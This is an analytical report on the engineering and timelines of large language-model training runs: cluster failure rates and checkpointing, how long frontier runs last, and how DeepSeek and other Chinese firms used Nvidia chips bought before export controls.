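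best interval between saves = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

A job that pauses for C seconds every T seconds to save a checkpoint loses a share C/T of its time. If failures come every M seconds on average, each one destroys about half an interval of work, a further loss of T/(2M). The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, which gives T = √(2CM).

MegaScale's software cuts the pause for each save to several seconds by copying the model's state into the server's main memory, then moving it to permanent storage in the background. The table assumes five seconds per save and ten minutes per restart. Wan and colleagues often saw restarts of more than ten minutes at 10,000 chips, while Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes at about 100,000 chips.

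| Cluster | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 chips, Llama 3's rate | 3.1 hours | 5½ minutes | 3% | 5% | 92% |
| 100,000 chips, Llama 3's rate | 30 minutes | 2¼ minutes | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| 100,000 chips, Meta's estimate | 18 minutes | 1¾ minutes | 10% | 56% | 35% |

The table's first row fits Meta's figure of more than 90%. At 100,000 chips, most of the lost time comes from restarts, and saving checkpoints more often doesn't shorten them. Opening the network connections alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first step after a restart can take several minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the useful share of time at 44%, or 8 minutes out of every 18. The table's 35% is lower because it also counts pauses and repeated work.

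Their solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failure doesn't restart the whole cluster. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others keep training. Once the group is ready, it copies the current state from a healthy one, contributes nothing for one step, and is then caught up with the rest. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised useful time to 80%. They tested the effect on model quality only on 256 chips and found no significant harm.

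After a sudden inflow of chips, failures can lengthen a training run by months. The 90-day figure for a run on 100,000 H200s does not include time lost to failures. The run would take 100 days if the cluster spent 90% of its time on useful training, 112 days at 80%, and more than 200 at 44%.

### Bring-up

Many of these failures come early in a cluster's life, and bring-up is meant to trigger them before training begins. It starts with burn-in, in which engineers run the new servers at full load so that weak parts fail. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from a Spanish team that trained its models on a brand-new cluster, notes that the cluster's newness made faulty accelerators more likely and required extra maintenance and performance tests.

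Burn-in doesn't catch every fault. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites evidence that training pushes chips hard enough to bring out defects that factory tests miss. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) from the Chinese phone maker vivo, repaired machines are more likely to fail again, and vivo's team leaves them out of large runs.

Engineers next test the cables, network cards and optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. If one of these is weak but not broken, it passes a simple connection test and then slows the whole job. *Mycroft* (2025) describes jobs that stop making progress without raising any alert, so the chips sit idle until somebody notices. *MCCL* cites a measurement in which slowdowns caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

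Silent data errors are worse, because the chip keeps working and returns a wrong number. *LLM-PRISM* notes that Meta blamed them for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, such numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Tracing them to seven servers took engineers between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

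ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a chip with such a fault. Wan and colleagues have since developed a faster search. They arrange the servers in a grid and rerun a shortened version of the job on each row separately, then on each column. The faulty server is where the bad row and column cross. They use this search as a last resort, and needed it for only 1.23% of failures in their 19 largest jobs.

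Broken machines also need replacements. IBM has reported that 2% to 5% of its hardware fails each month and that much of it has to go back to the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE*. LLM360 kept four of its 64 servers as spares. A buyer under export controls may have trouble getting repairs or replacements from Nvidia, so it would be wise to keep a larger share as spares. Part of any inflow is therefore kept out of the training job.

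At Colossus, xAI and its suppliers got the first section working in under three weeks. Part of the preparation doesn't need the chips. Meta's engineers built a tool that simulates a training job of 100,000 accelerators on ordinary processors. They used it to find that one coordination step would take nine seconds at full scale, and cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. The cluster then behaved as predicted.

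### GPT-4.5's two years of preparation

In a video from spring 2025, OpenAI's engineers said the GPT-4.5 project began about two years earlier, when they knew that a large new cluster was coming (Deciphr AI, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*). OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, 2025), so the project took a little under two years. That includes the training run itself, but much of the time went into planning and into trial runs, which one speaker called "very large de-risking runs".

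OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, but its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the team couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 with the same software, partly because no single cluster had enough chips. According to quotations from the video in Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, engineers kept fixing problems after the run began, which brought the estimated time to completion down from something like two years. The team kept working on one bug even though it crashed the job only once in every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to ignore.

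Tootoonchian said the run was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance. OpenAI has since developed a network protocol called MRC that keeps data moving when links fail, according to StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, a summary of an OpenAI podcast.

Two years is probably too long an estimate for a buyer who only wants to repeat a known recipe on more chips, because OpenAI was also trying new methods and aiming for ten times the compute.

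### How much of this skill China already has

ByteDance was running clusters of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips by September 2023. Wan and colleagues report that a job on 9,600 chips had 97% useful time over three months, and draw lessons from 19 jobs of at least that size. They also tested their recovery methods on 16,384 chips. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) describes a later ByteDance system for models that handle several kinds of data, and cites 2025 work on more than 12,000 chips.

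Companies other than ByteDance can also handle failures in large clusters. Alibaba's C4 finds faulty parts during training and triggers automatic recovery, and *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as in production use. Vivo reports 99% useful time on a cluster of thousands of chips. These are the companies' own figures, and each company may count useful time differently. But ByteDance's published details are at least as thorough as Meta's.

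There is no public evidence of a Chinese job anywhere near 100,000 chips. Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its time on 32,000 chips with ordinary restarts, so ByteDance could probably double its largest published job without inventing much. On the same assumptions as before (40% utilisation for 90 days), 16,384 H200s would produce about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 32,000 about 10²⁶. To reach the 3 × 10²⁶ of the 100,000-chip example in the same time, a Chinese developer would need something like Meta's method for keeping the rest of the cluster running after a failure. Meta has published how the method works, which should help others learn it faster, although Meta's own engineers needed a great deal of effort to get it running.

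The first large run of a buyer without a team like ByteDance's might look more like OPT-175B, in which Meta lost more than half of the training time despite using fewer than 1,000 chips.

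## How long frontier training runs last

Even on a cluster that rarely fails, pre-training a frontier model takes months. Developers can shorten a run by using more chips, since twice as many can in principle do the same work in half the time. Yet most of the largest documented runs since GPT-4 have taken about three months, whether the developer had 16,000 chips or 100,000.

### Documented runs

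Developers seldom publish both the number of chips and the number of days. Epoch AI's list of training times puts GPT-4 at 95 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that about 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so that cluster could have done at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a plausible utilisation of 33%.

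OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips, according to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*. How long the run lasted is much less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source.

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a run thousands of times smaller than the frontier, but its developers published the length of every stage.

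In the table, (d) marks a figure the developer disclosed and (e) marks an estimate. All durations from Epoch AI's list are marked (e), though some are probably based on developers' own papers. A dash means no figure is available.

| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Pre-training | From then to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (e) | 25,000 A100s (e) | 95 days (e) | about 7 months (d) |
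| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ (e) | – | 180 days (e) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (e) | – | 100 days (e) | – |
| ByteDance's MegaScale production run, published February 2024 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ (e) | over 10,000 (d) | 21 days (e) | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (e) | up to 16,384 H100s (d) | 89 days (e) | – |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (e) | 100,000 H100s (d) | 90 days (e) | 1½ months (d) |
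| EngGPT2, March 2026 | 5.5 × 10²² (d) | up to 512 A100s (d) | 23 days (d) | at least 18 days (e) |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | – | – | – | about 3 weeks (e) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | over 100,000 (d) | 90–120 days (e) | – |

The 90-day figure for Grok 3 is probably training time on the full cluster, because 200 million chip-hours would take 83 days on 100,000 chips. It can't be calendar time, because xAI had been training for five and a half months when pre-training ended.

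The three-week figure for Grok 4.6 is based on a forecast of when its initial training would end. Musk said on 18 July that it would finish the following week (IT之家, *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段*, 2026). xAI released the model on 12 August.

A developer with too few chips can make up part of the shortage by training for longer. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, trained for twice as long as Llama 3.1 405B and used a tenth of the compute. LG's EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days and used even less.

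### Are runs getting longer?

The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to 38 models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute to longer runs. That share looks too high, because compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, and on a logarithmic scale a factor of 1.4 accounts for only about a fifth of that growth.

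Training runs lengthened mostly before GPT-4. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, Google's PaLM took 64 in 2022 and GPT-4 took 95. If run lengths had kept growing 1.4-fold a year after GPT-4's release, a model released in September 2026 would have trained for about ten months. Astra's estimated training time is 90 to 120 days, and Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 trained for no longer than GPT-4. The extra compute since GPT-4 has come from more and faster chips.

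### Why a run can be too long

A very long run ties the developer to the chips and methods it started with, while competitors who start later get better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model of this effect.

Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline T, and the effective compute it can get per day grows at a steady rate g. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as extra computing power. A run that starts at time s keeps the speed available on that day, which is proportional to e^(gs), and lasts T − s. In total it collects

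C(s) = e^(gs) × (T − s)

A later start gives more speed and less time. The derivative with respect to s is

e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1]

This is positive while more than 1/g remains before the deadline, so waiting still pays, and negative when less than 1/g remains. The total is therefore largest when

T − s = 1/g

A quantity that triples every year has g = ln 3, or about 1.10. When factors multiply, their growth rates add. Sevilla and colleagues used 0.28 a year for the computing power that a dollar buys. For algorithms they used 0.54, based on a 44-fold gain measured over seven years in image-recognition models. The sum is 0.82, and 1/0.82 is 1.22 years, or nearly 15 months.

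Epoch AI's later analysis estimated algorithmic progress at 3x a year, a continuous growth rate of 1.10, and chip progress at 1.35x a year, a rate of 0.30. This lowered the limit on training length to 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The new estimate for algorithms accounts for almost all of the drop.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress give similar limits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: a halving of the compute needed every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a roughly fourfold gain each year. Amodei's guess would shorten the limit to about seven months.

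| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate g | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, 2022 rates | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms, 2022 rates | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Chips, algorithms and the developer's budget, 2022 rates | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms, later rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| The same, with algorithms at 4 times a year | 1.69 | 7.1 months |
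| Algorithms only, at 3 times a year | 1.10 | 10.9 months |

The third row assumes that the developer can't add chips once the run has started. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which it can. The limit then rises from 6.5 months to 10.2, because a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay the start of the run. This case is closer to what happens when chips arrive in batches.

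The last row fits a buyer under export controls that expects no better chip than the H200 for some time. Such a buyer gains less by waiting, so it can reasonably train about two months longer than a developer who can buy each new generation.

Effective compute also changes little near its peak. With g at 1.40 and the same deadline, a six-month run yields 94% as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run, and a three-month run still yields 67%. A developer who chooses three months has the cluster free for other work for more than five months beforehand.

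### Objections to the limit

Critics have disputed several of the model's assumptions, including that chips improve smoothly. A new generation arrives every year or two, so postponing a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing in hardware. Epoch AI replies that modeling progress in discontinuous steps wouldn't change its conclusions much. This is plausible because removing hardware progress entirely raises the limit only from 8.6 months to 10.9.

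Another objection is that the model charges the whole purchase to a single run, even though the owner can use the chips afterwards or rent them out. A short run on a large cluster is therefore much cheaper than the model implies. Sevilla and colleagues concede this for rented chips, where the incentive is to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a great many of them. Reuse and rental both favour shorter runs, so 8.6 months can still stand as an upper bound.

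The strongest objection is that developers don't choose run lengths this way. EngGPT2's team used A100s in 2026, presumably because it had access to them. Epoch AI itself thinks OpenAI limited GPT-5's training compute because scaling it further would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under market pressure to release. Developers who think like this stop training when further improvement isn't worth delaying the launch.

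Sevilla and colleagues answer that the rule can hold even if developers don't plan by it, because the lab whose run is closest to the best length will release the model with the most compute. The documented runs don't support this. Falcon-180B's six months came closer to the optimum than GPT-4's three, but GPT-4 had more than five times the compute because OpenAI had a much faster cluster.

The 8.6-month figure holds up reasonably well as a ceiling, though. Only two runs in Epoch AI's list lasted longer, and both trained game-playing systems, OpenAI Five (296 days) and DreamerV3 (272 days). No language model took more than 180 days. But the language models would fit any ceiling between six months and a few years equally well, so they are weak evidence for this one.

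### Why runs aren't much shorter

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence. Llama 3's 89-day run took roughly 1.3 million steps at about six seconds each. With ten times the chips, Meta could have tried to finish in nine days by making each step ten times faster or by taking a tenth as many steps.

The network soon limits how short a step can be. When engineers spread the same text over ten times as many chips, each chip has a tenth of the arithmetic to do, but the gradient it has to exchange with the others stays the same size. On Meta's network that exchange could take almost two seconds, too long for a step of 0.6 seconds.

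Fewer steps require a larger batch, the amount of text that the model processes in each step. More text makes the gradient more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2018 with the formula

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

The critical batch is roughly the size at which random variation in the text and the true direction of improvement contribute equally to the gradient. Doubling the batch from a tenth of that size to a fifth cuts the number of training steps by 45% and takes 9% more compute. Doubling it from the critical size cuts the steps by 25% and takes 50% more compute. The critical batch tends to grow as the model learns, so extra chips are most useful late in a run.

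Clusters can process larger batches efficiently. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes running a 220-billion-parameter model on an American supercomputer, going from 384 chip units to 12,288. The paper reports that 32 times the hardware gave about 29 times the speed, a scaling efficiency of about 90%. But the training run becomes proportionally shorter only if each batch improves the model in proportion to the batch's size.

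Higher utilisation won't shorten a run much either, because large runs have stayed in a narrow range. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about algorithmic progress, puts them between 38% and 55% from PaLM in 2022 to Llama 4 in 2025. A less practised team can get much lower utilisation. *EngGPT2* reports 21% in pre-training, and at that rate the 90-day run on 100,000 H200s at 40% would take almost six months.

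The final run also competes with other uses of the same chips. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Infobae estimates that Astra's run cost between $500 million and $1 billion, which would be 6% to 11% of the 2025 figure. A lab could move more of its research chips to the final run, but that would delay trial runs for the next model. Chips that serve paying users are even harder to reassign, because the lab would lose revenue and customers.

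A follower might need fewer experiments, since it can learn from what the leaders publish. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits this idea, but Z.ai did not. With only three companies, the evidence is inconclusive.

### What more chips can shorten

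A team with many new chips can shorten pre-training as long as the batch stays below the critical size and the network keeps up. The run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 90 days of pre-training on 100,000 H200s, and adding the six weeks that xAI spent on post-training and testing for Grok 3 brings the total to about 132 days. With 400,000 chips, pre-training would take 23 days at best, and if the six weeks stayed the same, the total would fall by about half, to 65 days.

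The stages after pre-training often use few chips, so adding more may hardly speed them up. In *EngGPT2*, the later stages apart from a day of long-context training (teaching the model to handle longer texts) took about 17 days, or two-fifths of the total training time. They ran on 64 chips or fewer and used only about 6% of the chip-hours. People have to inspect results and decide what to change, which takes days however many chips are free. Larger developers use far more compute after pre-training, especially for reinforcement learning, so they may gain more from extra chips at these stages.

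Developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models. Infobae reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects OpenAI's next training run to use 400,000 chips, but does not say when the run would start or how long it would take.

A team with fewer chips can train for longer instead. At 40% utilisation, about 34,000 H200s could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8.6 months, Epoch AI's limit on run length. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take two and a half years, far longer than even the 14 months at the top of Epoch AI's interval.

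Starting the big run early on old chips saves little time. If a company has 10,000 chips and will receive 100,000 equally fast ones in six months, training on the old chips until then does only as much computing as about 18 days on the new ones. The old chips are more useful for trial runs.

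## DeepSeek and the Nvidia chips bought before the controls

Some Chinese companies bought thousands of Nvidia chips while the sales were still legal and trained their best-known models months or years later. The delay was often about a year or longer, even though most of these buyers already had data centres and engineers who knew CUDA. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, whose parent company, High-Flyer, started stockpiling A100s in 2021.

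### High-Flyer's A100s

High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015, picks its trades with AI models. The fund says that in October 2016 it took its first live position chosen by a deep-learning model. Its first large cluster, Fire-Flyer I, had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021 High-Flyer spent a billion yuan on a successor, Fire-Flyer II, which grew to about 10,000 A100s.

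于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, quotes Liang as saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a great deal of computing power. High-Flyer planned for the A100 early and was one of the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get it. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many.

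High-Flyer designed the cluster for the smaller models of the time, not for large language models. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), most popular models in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters, so the engineers chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into a server like an ordinary expansion card. Each server had one network card for its eight chips, while Nvidia's standard server has nine network cards. The chips ran at about 83% of the standard version's speed, and each server cost 60% as much as Nvidia's. The engineers left room for fast links between pairs of chips and installed them once language models took off.

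High-Flyer kept the cluster busy in the meantime, running 1.35 million tasks totalling 56.74 million chip-hours in one year, with average occupancy above 96%. The average task used only 42 chip-hours, so the fund was mostly running small jobs.

Liang started hiring people to work on language models at the end of 2022, after ChatGPT became popular. High-Flyer announced its plans on 11 April 2023 and named the new company DeepSeek in May, about 1.5 to 2.5 years after the fund bought its first A100s.

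### H800s, V2 and V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. CSIS puts Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion in the year to October 2023, while the H800 was still legal, though this includes chips that are rarely used for AI. The date DeepSeek bought its H800s doesn't seem to be public, but if it bought them legally, it did so between October 2022 and October 2023.

It released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December:

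| Starting point | Date | To V2 | To V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer builds its A100 cluster | 2021 | 2½ to 3½ years | 3 to 4 years |
| Hiring for language models begins | late 2022 | about 1½ years | about 2 years |
| High-Flyer names DeepSeek | May 2023 | 12 months | 19 months |
| H800 sales become illegal | October 2023 | 7 months | 14 months |

The last row gives the shortest possible delay for H800s bought legally. For chips bought a year earlier, at the start of the legal period, the delay before V3 would be 26 months. If DeepSeek also trained V2 on H800s, V2 is a better guide to how soon it used them.

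The computation itself took only a small part of this time. DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage on 2,048 H800s, and dividing by the number of chips gives the days:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54 days |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2½ hours |
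| Total | 2,788,000 | 57 days |

The post-training figure counts only chip time. People must have spent far longer than an afternoon preparing examples and checking results. DeepSeek says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training computation at about 250 billion FLOP per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies 39% utilisation measured against the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The run used about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and just over a hundredth of Grok 3's. V3 competed with leading models on tests, but its training run wasn't a frontier run by compute.

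The technical report puts the cost at $5.576 million, which is about two months' rent on 2,048 H800s at an assumed $2 an hour each. This leaves out earlier research and the trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. The two figures are compatible because the larger one covers the purchase of a whole fleet.

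*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks DeepSeek's reported chip-hours using standard rules for how training compute grows with model size. It predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The check is rough because it applies a rule of thumb to the model's total size. It makes the reported run believable but doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used.

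### Training with slower links

Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the links between chips inside an H800 server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Meta trained Llama 3 by splitting the arithmetic of every layer across the eight chips of a server, which depends heavily on those links. DeepSeek split the model in other ways instead.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token, plus one that every token uses. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters every time, so it needs nearly ten times as much computation per token.

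The drawback is traffic. The experts sit on different chips in eight servers, so in every layer the tokens have to travel to their experts and the results have to travel back. Without further work, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. Its engineers dealt with this in several ways:

- They gave each server eight network cards of 400 gigabits, one per chip, or 16 times the capacity of a Fire-Flyer II server.
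- They changed the router so that a token's experts sit in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster internal links then pass it on to the right chips. In the worst case this halves the network traffic.
- They wrote a scheduler called DualPipe, which feeds text into the pipeline from both ends and lets a chip compute on one piece while it sends or receives another. Most of the communication then costs no extra time.
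- They wrote their own communication code, partly in an instruction language below CUDA. It reserves up to 20 of the small processors inside each chip for moving data, so these can't help with the training arithmetic.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit format, which is faster but less accurate. When an H800 adds up many 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in one of DeepSeek's tests the largest error was nearly 2%. To limit the errors, the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affected only its own group, and moved partial sums into 32-bit registers at short intervals. They kept sensitive parts of the model in higher precision.

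DeepSeek first tried 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss, which measures a model's prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers also halved that part of the traffic.

Nvidia didn't slow the H200's links, so a buyer of H200s doesn't need the workarounds for the H800. Mixture of experts and 8-bit training are useful on any of these chips. DeepSeek has published how it did both, so another lab can skip part of the development work, although running someone else's method at scale still takes practice.

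### How many chips DeepSeek owned

The 2,048 chips used to train V3 were only part of DeepSeek's stock, and estimates of the rest differ widely. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have misunderstood an estimate of 50,000 chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its slower Chinese versions. SemiAnalysis, the source of that estimate, breaks it down as follows. The last column uses IFP's speeds, which put the H20 at about 15% of the H100, and the A100's 16-bit speed.

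| Chip | SemiAnalysis' estimate | In H100s of equal peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 |

So even if every number is right, DeepSeek had a little over half of the computing power that Wang's claim implies.

The 10,000 H100s are the most contentious, because nobody could legally sell them to a Chinese company. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had a reason to conceal them. It also cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's design choices make most sense for a team working with slow links between chips. CSIS takes this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but not that it used only H800s. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on H100s.

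Zhao and colleagues designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate. The other H800s may have been in separate clusters, or there may have been fewer than 10,000 of them. With all 16,384 places filled and the same utilisation, a 54-day run would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. By this account, the controls limited the size of DeepSeek's run more than they delayed it.

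If DeepSeek did have 10,000 H800s, the chips could supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and V3's whole training used about 3% of that. The rest could go to trial runs, failed ideas and serving users.

### Other Chinese buyers

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and a further $4 billion of chips for 2024. The October rule came before the 2024 deliveries could start. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) calls the buying by ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu an arms race and reports that some cards on the Chinese market were still in their boxes.

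In February 2024, ByteDance described a MegaScale production run that used about as much compute as DeepSeek's V3. By that measure, ByteDance was ten months ahead of DeepSeek. It hasn't said which model the run trained. It launched its Doubao models for business customers in May 2024.

Alibaba built a network for training language models on H800s, as An and colleagues note. Tencent told investors in November 2023 that it had enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. Baidu said the same month that its reserve would last a year or two. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, borrowed money in 2023 to buy chips before the rules tightened.

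| Buyer | Chips and the date they were in hand | Early competitive model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | H800s, by October 2023 | V3, December 2024 | at least 14 months |
| ByteDance | over 10,000, by September 2023 | Doubao, May 2024 | at least 8 months |
| Alibaba | H800s, by October 2023 | Qwen2.5, September 2024 | at least 11 months |
| Tencent | H800s, by November 2023 | Hunyuan-Large, November 2024 | at least 12 months |
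| Baidu | A800s, ordered by August 2023 | ERNIE 4.0, October 2023 | unclear |
| 01.AI | Nvidia chips, during 2023 | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | about 12 to 18 months |

Which model counts as competitive is a matter of judgement, and choosing an earlier model would shorten some gaps. The larger weakness is that, except in DeepSeek's case, the listed chips are only assumed to have trained the listed model, and the table uses the last legal date for H800s. Baidu's row is the least informative, because ERNIE 4.0 came out so soon after the reported order that Baidu probably trained it on chips it already had.

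### Why the models took so long

High-Flyer's A100s were fast enough to train a model of V3's size. At V3's utilisation, 10,000 standard A100s would do 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 days, and High-Flyer's slower version would need about 42 days. The A100 has no equivalent of the H800's 8-bit training format, and this could at most double the time, to 12 weeks. The low-bandwidth network would have added to this, perhaps a lot, but the chips' arithmetic speed doesn't explain a delay of three years.

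Until late 2022 High-Flyer wasn't trying to build a large language model, and then it needed people to do it. Liang lent DeepSeek some of the fund's staff and filled the core technical posts mostly with recent graduates. The fund had run its own clusters for years, so the new team had less to learn about hardware than most start-ups.

DeepSeek spent much of the next two years developing its methods. One young researcher had the idea for the attention method introduced in V2, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said a team spent months getting it to work. The 8-bit trials took additional time. DeepSeek tests each technique on small models, tunes it briefly on a large one, and only then combines the techniques in a single full run.

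Liang also estimated that China's best developers were behind in methods. They needed about twice the computing power for the same result because their model designs and training were weaker, and that doubled again because they used data less efficiently. A developer with both disadvantages would need 360 days for a 90-day run, or would have to settle for a quarter of the effective compute. Liang gave no evidence for these numbers, but he was comparing such models daily.

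By mid-2024 Liang was saying that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That fits a network with about seven-eighths of its places for chips empty. The cause of delay had therefore changed. At first High-Flyer had chips but no language-model project. Later, DeepSeek had too few chips for the run its engineers had planned.

The bigger companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, also needed chips to serve hundreds of millions of users, and a chip that is ranking videos or answering questions can't train a model at the same time. DeepSeek put research first and had no consumer app when it made V2. Tencent may be an example of the effect. In May 2025, a year and a half after its first statement, it again told investors that it had enough high-end chips for a few more generations of models. Its stock wouldn't have lasted that long if it had gone into the largest possible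 training runs. Tencent may have saved its chips because it couldn't replace them or because it found smaller runs good enough, and outsiders can't tell how many chip hours went to products.

### How a stockpile ages

Waiting shortens the time a chip can be used for frontier training, even if the chip never breaks. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017 that seem to have left frontier use, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for older designs was 2.6 years.

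The clock starts when Nvidia releases the chip, so a buyer who gets it late gets only what is left. Counting from Nvidia's announcements gives these dates:

| Chip | Announced | Median end of frontier use | End at the longest lifespan so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | April 2024 | November 2024 |
| H100, and the H800 derived from it | March 2022 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| H200 | November 2023 | October 2027 | May 2028 |

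Although High-Flyer had bought its A100s early, the chip had been out for three years by the time the company named DeepSeek, and had 11 months left of the median frontier life. V2 appeared a month after those 11 months ended. If High-Flyer had started its language-model work as soon as the cluster opened, it would have had about two more years to use the chips within that life.

These dates are approximate. Five designs are a small sample, and Nvidia shipped the H100 and the H200 several months after announcing them, which makes the end dates later. But developers publish models weeks or months after training ends, so the true lifespans are slightly shorter than Epoch AI's figures. The hardware behind some of the frontier models is unknown.

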